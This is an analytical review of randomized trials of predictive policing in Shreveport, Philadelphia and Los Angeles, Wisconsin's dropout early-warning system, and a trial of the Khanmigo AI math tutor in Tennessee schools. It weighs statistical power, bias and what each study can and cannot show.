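Police forces had a reasonable way to choose where to patrol before companies began selling them crime forecasts. Crime clusters in a small share of a city's blocks, and analysts have long used recent offences to map these clusters, called hot spots. Sending officers there often helps. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of hot-spot interventions reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder.

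Place-based forecasting replaces the map of past crimes with a model's estimate of where the next ones will happen. The software divides a city into squares about a block wide, calculates each square's risk for the coming shift or month, and highlights the riskiest. If the same blocks have the most burglaries every month, officers will go to the same places with either map. A forecast improves on the map of past crimes only when it picks different squares, those squares turn out to have more crime, and officers who go there prevent some of it.

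Randomized trials in Shreveport, Philadelphia and Los Angeles offer better evidence about predictive policing than police departments' promising early results, although none of the trials is easy to interpret. In Atlanta, for example, police tried a program called PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% there while it rose elsewhere, and the department expanded the program to the whole city, according to R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Crime trends in two zones can differ from those in the rest of a city for many reasons other than the program.

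### Shreveport: forecasts against hot-spot maps

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomized trial of predictive policing from June to December 2012. RAND, the research institute that evaluated the trial, calls it the first of its kind to be published. The trial covered six of the department's 13 districts, four with high crime and two with medium crime. Half the districts at each level, chosen at random, received forecasts, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from the policing research centre CEBCP.

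The department's own analysts built the model, which estimated the chance of at least one burglary, theft or vehicle theft in each 400-foot square in the next month. Its seven inputs included recent property crimes, vandalism, calls about disorderly conduct and the presence of residents on probation or parole. The map highlighted squares with an estimated chance of 40% or more. When the analysts checked the model against records from late 2011, the highlighted squares contained 48% of property crimes. The estimates were much too high, since squares rated at 60% or more had a crime in only about 25% of months, but a model that overstates risk can still rank squares usefully.

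The three comparison districts also had overtime money for special operations against property crime, and they aimed these operations at clusters of recent offences. Unlike the forecast districts, they could also call in a citywide response unit. The trial therefore tested what a forecast adds to hot-spot policing. It could not show whether patrolling the forecast squares is better than running no special operations.

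RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. It also estimated that the forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less on these operations. That saving would be a benefit, but the estimate assumes both groups would otherwise have spent about the same, and patrols in the forecast districts declined partly because the department ran short of staff.

### Why Shreveport found no difference

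RAND considered three explanations: the trial had too little power, the police did not carry out the plan, or the plan was flawed.

The trial had little statistical power because it had only six districts, and their monthly crime counts were low and erratic. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, quote RAND's calculation that crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by 30% for the trial to detect the change. A new map was unlikely to achieve that when the comparison districts were already policing hot spots. The trial would probably have missed a 10% reduction, even though a reduction of that size would have been valuable.

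The failure to carry out the plan is the best documented of the three. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a common strategy, but they never did. One command, which ran two of the forecast districts, sent out pairs of officers who did not answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations and asked them about property crime in the area. The other command sent officers out alone, had them answer routine calls too, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. It struggled to find volunteers, partly because few of the available cars had air conditioning. Across the three districts, officers spent 1,316 hours on the programme in July and 410 in September.

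In the two districts with the more intensive approach, property crime was 35% lower than in their comparison districts during the first four months, but the difference then disappeared. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), a summary from the US agency that funded the trial, links this to the decline in effort. The timing fits that explanation only loosely, because hours had already dropped by almost two-thirds in September, which was one of those first four months. The comparison districts also stepped up their own operations in the last two months to stop thefts of holiday presents, which would have narrowed the gap.

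The 35% figure comes from an exploratory analysis of two districts out of three and four months out of seven. In a trial this small, some combination of districts and months will often show a large drop by chance. Even if the drop was real, the officers' intensive approach may have caused it, and the same approach might have worked just as well with an ordinary hot-spot map.

There is also some evidence that the plan was flawed, because the forecasts may have given officers little new information. Analysts first ran the model several times a week, but switched to once a month because the highlighted squares hardly changed. From the third month, the maps also showed recent crimes and emergency calls, as officers had requested, so they included much of what a conventional map shows. However, the department had chosen this model partly because it highlighted some places that police had overlooked.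 NIJ suggests that future studies check how much the two kinds of map change where officers patrol.

The plan also did not specify what officers should do once they arrived. Even an accurate prediction may change nothing without an effective response, and Wisconsin's warnings about students likely to drop out of school have the same problem.

### Philadelphia: a marked car and three fewer crimes

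Philadelphia's experiment mainly tested different police responses to crime forecasts. In 2015, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 of the city's 22 police districts to four groups of five. Five districts policed as usual, without access to the forecasts. In the other 15, officers heard at roll call which areas the software had picked. Five of those districts also assigned a marked car to patrol the areas, and another five assigned an unmarked car.

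A program called HunchLab used past crimes, the time and date, and local features such as bus stops and schools to pick three 500-foot squares per district for each eight-hour shift. The trial's rules made its task harder. It had to pick three squares even in districts with little crime, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. On days when a control district had any property crime, the three squares contained on average 18% to 33% as much of it as the best possible three would have, depending on the district.

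Officers could not patrol a single block for a whole shift, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjoining squares. In the control districts, these enlarged target areas covered about 7% of the land and had 14% of the property crime.

With a marked car, the estimated number of property crimes in the target areas was 31% lower than in the control districts, but the 95% interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher. The paper reports a p-value of 0.208, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. This value is labelled two-sided, but it fits the interval only if it is one-sided. The two-sided value would be about 0.4, so if the cars had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

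The interval is so wide because there was very little crime to prevent. Over three months, the target areas in the five control districts had 68 property crimes in total, ranging from 8 to 22 per district. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe said that the 31% reduction amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. Even without any intervention, the counts in the control districts differed by as many as 14 crimes.

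The other results also showed no clear effect. Estimated property crime was 11% higher where officers only heard about the forecasts and 13% higher with unmarked cars, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out large changes in either direction. Some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognize the unmarked cars. The researchers then randomized the districts again and repeated the experiment for violent crime over three winter months. The control districts' target areas had only 24 violent crimes in that time. Estimated violent crime was 56% higher where officers only heard about the forecasts, 24% higher with marked cars and 4% higher with unmarked cars, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

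Ratcliffe and colleagues write that they know of no theoretical reason for the increases in violence and advise great caution about them. They more readily accept the 31% fall in property crime, which their abstract calls a substantial benefit. They have some reason to, since a visible police car is a plausible deterrent and earlier hot-spot trials found similar effects. But the experiment's evidence for that fall is about as weak as its evidence for the 56% rise in violence.

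The control districts had no extra car, so even a clear success would not have shown whether the forecasts helped. A car following last year's hot-spot map might have done as well.

### Small target areas and undetectable success

Taylor and Ratcliffe, who ran the Philadelphia trial, later calculated how likely it had been to detect an effect within the three squares alone. At least one property crime occurred there on 3.3% of days in the control districts and 1.3% of days in the marked-car districts, which is 60% lower. If marked cars really had an effect that large, the trial had about a 14% chance of detecting it.

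The researchers then considered hypothetical changes to the trial. The police might have let the property-crime phase run twice as long if Pope Francis had not visited in September 2015. The paper's title refers to that visit.

| Imagined trial | Chance of detecting a 60% fall |
|---|---|
| As conducted | 14% |
| Twice as many days | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% |
| A city the size of London, with 23 districts per group | 32% |
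| Target areas 5 times as large | 36% |
| Target areas 10 times as large | 63% |
| Target areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Extra days barely help because they only measure the same ten districts more precisely. The districts still differ in lasting ways, and with five on each side, chance can easily put the quieter ones in the same group. Extra districts help more, but few cities have 46. Of the single changes, only much larger target areas reached the 80% that researchers usually aim for. A second method, which simulated trials from the daily records, gave higher figures, but larger areas were still the only single change that reached 80%. Areas five times as large appeared to be enough.

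The calculation for larger areas assumes that crime rises in proportion to the area, although the software has already picked the riskiest squares. It also assumes that one car remains equally effective over 15 times as many blocks. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge both assumptions, and their simulations suggest that a weaker effect would still be detectable in larger areas. They also warn that larger areas would put more residents under police scrutiny. These programs are sold on their ability to narrow the search to a block or two, so a trial with areas large enough to be informative would test a different product.

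The 60% fall is itself unreliable because it is based on only 15 days with a crime in the five control districts and 6 in the five marked-car districts. Large effects found in small trials are usually overestimates. If the true effect was smaller, the chance of detecting it was below 14%. This strengthens the argument that the trial had too little statistical power, but it undermines the paper's description of the marked cars as "demonstrably effective".

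### Los Angeles: better forecasts and an uncertain fall in crime

The most favourable results come from Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published in 2015. Their model borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the risk of aftershocks nearby. A burglary can similarly raise the risk of another on the same block, perhaps because the burglar returns. The expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

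λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-term rate, estimated from the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, which occurred at time tᵢ. Each crime leads to θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the increase fades.

The researchers first compared the model with police crime analysts. For each shift, both chose twenty boxes, 150 metres on a side, which officers did not see, and the researchers counted the crimes inside them. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. In one district of Kent, in England, the figures were 9.8% for the model and 6.8% for the analyst, and in another they were 6.8% and 4.0%. The claim that the forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts comes from these results. Random boxes would have contained about 1% of crimes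 in Southwest and 0.1% in Kent, so the analysts did much better than chance, but most crime happened outside both sets of boxes.

The model beat the Southwest analyst partly because its boxes moved less. The analyst followed the latest crimes and kept only 27% of the boxes in place from one day to the next, while the model kept 97% the next day and 62% after a month. A simple map of the past year's hot spots would also have changed little and might have captured much of the same advantage. Mohler and colleagues showed that the model outperformed maps of the past three and seven days. They cite other studies in which similar models also beat long-term maps, but the field trial did not include such a map.

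The researchers tested the effect on crime in three Los Angeles divisions over a total of 510 days. Each day the analyst and the model both drew maps, and a random draw decided whose maps officers received. The maps looked the same apart from the position of the boxes, which officers patrolled when they had time, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. This design isolates the forecast's effect better than the other two trials do, because the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions. The police in Kent never received the boxes, so the evidence on crime comes only from Los Angeles.

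The 7.4% reduction comes from a regression of each day's crime count on the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not from a comparison of the two sets of days. On days with the model's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58.

The trial randomly assigned the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they would have had less on days with more crime, even if the patrols prevented nothing. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the divisions, so any downward trend in crime there would look like an effect of patrol. The regression accounted for differences between divisions but not for changes over time.

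With the analyst's map, the same regression gave a reduction about half as large, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are so imprecise that chance could easily explain the difference between them, but the paper treats that difference as evidence for the model.

A 7.4% fall is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy test. When officers did not have the model's map, its boxes contained less than 5% of Southwest's crime, so preventing every crime in them would have reduced the total by less than 5%. Over 117 days in each condition, the boxes had 46 crimes without the map and 38 with it. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from streets outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that patrols deter crime nearby, but the trial did not show this happening.

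The crime totals allow a rough version of the randomized comparison. In the Foothill division, 346 crimes occurred on 62 days with the model's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the model's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The Southwest totals are not comparable because they leave out some shifts on the analyst's days. These figures do not rule out a benefit. Foothill's alone are compatible with anything from about 14% less crime to 16% more. Even by the paper's own estimates, the model's map would have an advantage of only about four percentage points over the analyst's, which was too small for the trial to detect reliably. With some 4,000 crimes in all, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 9% or more.

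Mohler and Brantingham, two of the paper's seven authors, co-founded PredPol, the company that sells such forecasts, and they and three other authors held its stock. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses these ties, and its accuracy results are simple counts that leave little room for interpretation. The ties matter more for the crime estimate, because it depends on the choice of analysis. The paper projects that using the model throughout Los Angeles would save $17 million a year, but only in comparison with not patrolling the boxes at all. The same method gives savings of $8 million for the analysts' maps.

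### What the three trials compared

| | Shreveport | Philadelphia | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Districts | Districts | Days |
| Number of units | 6 | 20, in four groups | 510, in three divisions |
| Comparator | Overtime patrols guided by maps of recent crime | Usual policing | The same patrols guided by an analyst's map |
| Police response | Overtime operations that differed between commands | Roll-call information, with or without a dedicated car | Spare time spent in the boxes |
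| Result for property crime | No significant difference | 31% lower with marked cars, not significant | 7.4% lower, from a regression on patrol time |

The percentages in the last row come from different comparisons. The Philadelphia figure compares crime with and without an extra car, and the Los Angeles figure compares crime under more and less patrol. Only the Shreveport figure compares crime when police used forecasts with crime when they used another map, and that trial could have detected only a very large difference. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether forecasts add nothing to hot-spot policing or prevent a modest share of crime.

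A longer trial with a daily draw like the one in Los Angeles could show whether the forecasts reduce crime more than a good hot-spot map does, by comparing total crime on the two sets of days. It would need to deal with carry-over, because a patrol that deters burglars for more than a day would also reduce crime on days assigned to the other map. Mohler and colleagues suggest switching maps weekly or leaving gaps between conditions, but either would make the trial even longer.

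### After the early programmes

By the National Academies' workshop in June 2024, many of the early programmes had ended or changed, and several speakers said that the term "predictive policing" was no longer in wide use. But police software now often includes some crime prediction. HunchLab, for example, continued under a new name after the company ShotSpotter acquired it in 2018.

Most of the newer evidence is about accuracy. At the workshop, Youngsub Lee of University College London presented a review of 161 studies. It classed only six as randomized real-world tests, and the other 155 tested algorithms on past records. The six include the Shreveport and Philadelphia trials but not the one in Los Angeles. They also include a study of traffic crashes and a 2008 trial that chose its locations partly from officers' opinions, so few of them tested crime-forecasting software. The table Lee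 presented lists Philadelphia's result as a 31% reduction without mentioning that it was not statistically significant.

One of the six trials, by Carter and colleagues (2021), did report a significant benefit. It directed patrols using a measure of social harm that combined crimes with drug overdoses, and found that the cost of harm fell by $38.60 for every 10.4 minutes of policing. This suggests that patrols guided by data can help, but it does not show whether a forecast is better than a hot-spot map. Lee concluded that predictive models can reduce crime, but that the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh concerns such as heavier policing of poor neighbourhoods.

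None of the six trials compared forecasts with hot-spot maps on a larger scale than the Shreveport trial. Ratcliffe told the workshop about a Swedish study in which adding social and physical features of places made predictions more accurate, but predictions based on past crimes alone were already very good. If that holds in other cities, forecasts can improve only slightly on an up-to-date map of past crime, and detecting such a small improvement would take a much larger trial than those in Shreveport, Philadelphia or Los Angeles.

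## Wisconsin's dropout warnings: accurate predictions, no clear gain in graduation

Shreveport's police received crime forecasts but had no agreed plan for acting on them. Wisconsin's schools were in a similar position after the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) began predicting in 2012 which middle school students would not finish high school on time. The predictions ranked students well by risk. However, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) could not establish that the predictions led more students to graduate.

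About 6,000 students a year were dropping out of the state's public schools, according to Wisconsin DPI's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department first sought money to help them, requesting $20 million in 2011 for grants to struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding, and the department turned to predicting which students might drop out.

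### Red, yellow and green

DEWS gives each student a score from 0 to 100 for the estimated chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. It uses more than 40 pieces of information, including the past year's attendance, suspensions, school changes and test scores, as well as race, family income and statistics about the student's school. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew.

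Schools saw a colour next to each student's name. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the colour depends on how the student's score compares with a threshold of 78.5, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. A student is red (high risk) if the score plus the margin is below 78.5, green (low risk) if the score minus the margin is above 78.5, and yellow (moderate risk) otherwise.

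The department recommended that schools attend to students labelled red first, but did not require it. It called the score a "starting point for inquiry" and let schools set their own thresholds. The main users were high school counsellors, who used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. A red label might lead to tutoring, counselling or nothing, depending on the school.

### How accurate the labels were

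Perdomo and colleagues had nearly a decade of data and checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students whose outcomes were known. The AUROC was 0.80, somewhat below the system developer's estimate of 0.86.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 11% | under 70% |
| Yellow | 6% | 83% |
| Green | 83% | nearly 97% |

The Markup reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate. This figure roughly matches the first row of the table, but it sounds worse than it is. A red label means that a student's estimated chance of graduating is below about 75%, and most students with a 70% chance will graduate. Students labeled red still failed to graduate on time at about three times the statewide rate. Some may also have graduated because the label got them help, and the system's predictions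 for them would count as errors.

The scores were too pessimistic, especially for White students. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 35 and others about 60. The system would label both groups red, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, even though DPI had built the system partly to narrow the state's racial gap in graduation.

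### Students on either side of the line

Red students graduate less often than yellow ones because they were already at higher risk, so a plain comparison cannot show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares only students very close to the threshold. For example, with a margin of 3, a student who scores 75.4 is labeled red (78.4) and one who scores 75.6 is labeled yellow (78.6), although they are otherwise nearly the same. If red labels bring help that works, the graduation rate should be higher just on the red side of the threshold than just on the yellow side.

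The researchers estimated the size of the jump with a regression:

chance of graduating = a + τR + bd + cdR

Here d is the student's distance from the threshold, and R is 1 for red students and 0 for yellow ones. The terms with b and c let graduation rise with the score at a different rate on each side of the threshold. The remaining difference, τ, is the effect of the red label. The analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

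| Comparison | Students | Estimated gain in graduation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow, within 1 point of the line | 1,888 | 4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Red and yellow, within half a point | 952 | 5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Red and yellow, within 2 points | 3,461 | 2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Yellow and green, within 1 point | 2,746 | 2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The first row is the main result. Students just above and just below the line had similar attendance, family income and other characteristics, and scores didn't cluster suspiciously on one side, so the comparison seems fair. Perdomo and colleagues describe the result as insensitive to the width of the window. Every interval does include zero, but the estimate halves when the window doubles. A wider window includes less similar students, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily better, but there is little reason to rely on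 4.8.

A gain of that size would be worthwhile, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If every red student gained as much, about 340 more students would graduate each year. But the interval is so wide that the true gain would have had to be about 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that is a large effect to expect from a coloured label. The data therefore don't establish The Markup's claim that DEWS "has had no effect" on red students' graduation.

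### What the comparison cannot detect

The result applies to students near the cutoff. A student with a score of 40, well inside the red category, may benefit more from a counsellor's attention than a borderline student would, or may need far more help than a counsellor can offer.

The design also can't measure the effect of the whole system, because DEWS covered students on both sides of the line. If counsellors helped yellow students as well as red ones, or looked at the scores and ignored the colours, DEWS could have raised graduation without producing a jump at the line. Conversely, a counsellor with time for only one more student might choose the red one over the yellow one, and graduation would then jump at the line even if the label had only moved help from one student to another.

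Perdomo and colleagues tried a second test that does not depend on the cutoff between labels. If the labels affected whether students graduated, adding a student's DEWS score and label to the same underlying data should improve predictions of graduation. Adding them raised the AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This test assumes that the small differences between yearly models are effectively random, which is hard to check.

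Assigning whole schools at random would measure the system's full effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe two such trials of other early warning systems. The US Department of Education ran the first in 2014, in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a system. After a year, slightly fewer of their students were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed, and many schools had struggled to put it into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools, published in 2019, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow ninth-graders to graduation.

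### How schools used the labels

About two-thirds of districts opened the DEWS data each year, and those with lower graduation rates did so more often. But when The Markup surveyed districts informally, only 38% of the 80 that replied said they used the predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent said. In another district, staff had not known the predictions existed.

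A high-risk label could also have consequences besides extra help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. Students told The Markup that the label was stigmatizing, and some were upset to learn that race was one of the inputs. García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* says that a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union sees a potential civil rights violation if no demonstrable benefit offsets that stigma.

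A DPI spokesperson told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the reporters had misunderstood how DEWS worked. Six months after the investigation, Wisconsin DPI told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met schools' needs. It removed the data on 12 October 2023, and the notice was still on its website in August 2026.

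Wisconsin's graduation rate has since reached a record. IB Madison's *Wisconsin high school graduation rates increase* gives an on-time rate of 92% for 2024–25. Most of those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the record is not evidence that the warnings were useless. Even if the chance of graduating had risen by five points for every student rated red, the state's rate would have risen by only about half a point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes.

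### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that identifying students at risk was never the main difficulty. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that much of a student's risk can be predicted from their school and district. To test this, they trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending. They then used each model to pick the 11% at highest risk among about 40,000 other students. Of the students picked using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data.

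The researchers consider this difference irrelevant because they assume that if help raises a 61% chance of graduating by five points, it will also raise a 68% chance by five points. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. The table shows how many more students graduate in an invented example where each method picks 1,000 students.

| What the help does | Picked with individual data (390 would not graduate) | Picked by school and district (320 would not graduate) |
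|---|---|---|
| Raises everyone's chance by 5 points | 50 | 50 |
| Rescues one in eight who would not graduate | 49 | 40 |

If the help works in the second way, choosing students by individual data would produce about a fifth more graduates than choosing by school. The help could also work best for students only slightly behind, which would favour choosing by school, because the students picked that way had better attendance and test scores. Nobody has measured which of these is true in Wisconsin.

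Choosing students by school also misses struggling students in good schools. One in ten students in the test fell outside the school-based group despite having less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model. Perdomo and colleagues reply that staff in those schools have more time for such students.

The finding removes one objection to spending on whole schools, that the money is wasted on students who would graduate anyway. In the state's five weakest high schools, about 70% of students graduate, roughly the same as among students labelled red statewide, so targeting red students would waste almost as much. These five schools, out of more than 500, also produce a tenth of all dropouts, though spending there would not reach the other nine-tenths. The study did not test any school-wide programme. A school can predict dropout very well because of the poverty around it,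 and in that case smaller classes or better buildings might change little.

In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt use a mathematical model to make the argument more general. They find that individual predictions beat school-level or neighbourhood-level statistics only when inequality between the schools or neighbourhoods is low and the budget is high.

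Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reached a different conclusion about St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. They simulated outreach workers who visit rental properties to prevent evictions. With enough money to visit every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, choosing individual properties prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighbourhoods. Only 8.5% of properties were high-risk, whereas three in ten students in Wisconsin's weakest schools need help. The high-risk properties were also scattered, even in a segregated area, so most visits to a whole neighbourhood were wasted.

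The St. Louis result also depends on Mashiat and colleagues' assumption that a visit cuts a household's risk of eviction by a fixed percentage (30% in this case), which makes visits to the riskiest households the most valuable. Perdomo and colleagues instead assumed that help has an effect of a fixed number of percentage points. Neither figure comes from a trial of the help itself.

### Better predictions or more help

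A school system with some money to spare can improve its predictions or help more students. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out when each is the better choice. In his simplest model, the benefit of help varies between people along a bell curve, and the total benefit per member of the population is

V = αμ + γσφ(z)

Here α is the share of people who get help, μ is the average benefit and σ is how much the benefit varies (its standard deviation). The correlation between predicted and actual benefit is γ, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off that leaves a share α above it. The first term is what a school would achieve by choosing students at random, and the second is what it gains by choosing those with the highest predicted benefit instead.

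In an example with invented numbers, a district has 10,000 students and can tutor 500 of them. Tutoring adds an average of 5 days of attendance a year, with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's predictions correlate at 0.4 with the actual benefit.

| Students tutored | Correlation | Extra days attended |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 (random choice) | 2,500 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 6,600 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 7,700 |
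| 600 | 0.4 | 7,800 |
| 500 | 1 (perfect prediction) | 12,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 12,000 |

Some prediction is much better than none. After that, tutoring 100 more students helps about as much as raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5, and doubling the number of places helps nearly as much as perfect prediction. Perdomo shows that when few people can get help, adding places for another 1% of students is worth roughly γ/α times as much as raising the correlation by 0.01, and more if the average benefit is large. In the example the ratio is about 11, so the district should add places unless that 1% costs more than 11 times as much as the 0.01 increase in correlation.

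The result holds only if the help benefits most people who get it. The model also assumes that the predictions estimate how much each person would benefit. DEWS predicted the risk of dropping out instead, and the students at highest risk are not necessarily the ones tutoring helps most.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) reports a similar pattern in predicting which of 274,515 German jobseekers would stay unemployed for more than a year. The model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% at highest risk found 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. A much simpler model that fits on a sheet of paper did almost as well. Better prediction helped more than wider screening mainly when the model explained almost nothing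 or almost everything. The analysis did not measure whether the people identified would go on to get jobs.

*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that very coarse estimates of how much different groups benefit from help can still lead to a nearly ideal allocation. Wisconsin had detailed estimates of students' dropout risk but hardly any of how much they would benefit from help. A simple trial of tutoring or counselling among students labelled red might have been more useful to its schools than a more accurate risk score.

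## An AI tutor in Tennessee schools: small gains that the AI is not needed to explain

Wisconsin's software could identify students who needed help, but schools had to find that help themselves, whereas an AI tutor offers it directly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that human tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores vary) on average, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while an LLM can discuss a student's mistake for almost nothing.

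Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, introduced an LLM tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo gives students hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it in a randomized trial over two school years. Students who used Khan Academy with Khanmigo learned slightly more maths than other students, but the trial gives little reason to credit the AI.

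### Daily sessions in 18 schools

Middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, hold daily maths sessions for students who are behind. A teacher or specialist works with four to eight students for 25 to 40 minutes. In each of 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued their usual sessions. The trial included 53 clusters, 28 with the programme and 25 without it, and about 2,500 students between 2024 and 2026. Khan Academy supplied data on how students used its site but did not design or run the trial.

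The sessions were compulsory, so the programme avoided the common problem of students never opening educational software. Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. The timetable allowed for more than two hours, but schools often shortened or cancelled sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences.

Students in the comparison grades often used other software. Only four schools used no software in those sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with other kinds of practice. The most common program, Waggle, adapts its exercises to each student but has no conversational AI. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this was a tougher comparison than a classroom without technology, and that it is the one that matters to a district deciding what to buy. His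 argument is fair for the programme as a whole.

### A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year

The researchers measured learning with MAP, a standardized test that the district gives all its students each term. The table shows the intention-to-treat effect on a year's progress, with intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| School year | Effect (SD) | 95% interval | Implied effect of a full year's participation (SD) |
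|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.020 | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.024 |
| 2025–26 | 0.084 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.142 |
| Both years | 0.062 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.089 |

A gain of 0.06 SD would move an average student up by about two percentiles. The larger effect in the second year is consistent with the increase in average practice from 5.7 to 10.8 hours a year, but chance could easily explain the difference between the years. The licence costs about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be good value.

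These estimates adjust for students' earlier scores. In the analysis by term, the gain is 0.040 SD with the adjustment and 0.003 SD without it. Students in the Khan Academy grades started each term about 0.04 SD behind the others on average and finished roughly level with them. The researchers had registered the adjusted analysis in advance.

The MAP test may slightly favour Khan Academy, because the site uses students' MAP scores to choose their exercises. Oreopoulos and Low had also registered the state's annual maths exam, which has no such link to the site, as a main outcome, but those results were not ready when they published in August 2026.

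The figure of 0.14 SD is an estimate of the effect of attending all year. Students left the sessions when their scores improved enough, and by the last term 40% of the sample no longer attended. The researchers kept these students in the analysis, since dropping them would have removed many of those who had gained most. They then divided the effect for 2025–26 by the share of the time that students spent in the programme, about 0.6. This calculation assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

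Khan calls 0.14 the more important number and describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the sessions for the whole year, but the researchers did not measure it that way. They rescaled a smaller estimate from the better of the two years. Rescaling did not make the estimate more certain, and its interval runs from about zero to 0.28. When the researchers compared only students who were still attending, the gain per term was 0.039 SD, almost the same as for everyone. This comparison probably understates the effect because successful students had left.

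### Comparing the gains with practice without AI

Students assigned to the programme spent more time on Khan Academy, worked on exercises at their own level, and had access to Khanmigo. No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from the effect of practice. To judge what the AI added, Oreopoulos and Low had to rely on a separate study of the same site without AI.

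That study, *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026), used changes over three years in how much the same teachers' and schools' students practised to estimate how practice relates to test scores. The sample was about 200,000 students, who spent an average of six hours a year on the site, according to Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026). Each hour of practice was associated with a gain of 0.0047 SD on the MAP test, or 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students were quickest to turn practice into mastered skills. The Tennessee trial's gain of 0.0072 SD per hour is between the two, so practice alone could account for all of it.

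This is weak evidence that the AI added nothing. The interval for the Tennessee figure runs from just below zero to about 0.015, three times the average without AI. Also, the earlier study was not randomized. Brunskill told Stanford that her team did its best to account for other influences, but teachers who assign more practice may also change their teaching in other ways. She advises Khan Academy on research, two of her co-authors work there, and Oreopoulos co-wrote both studies.

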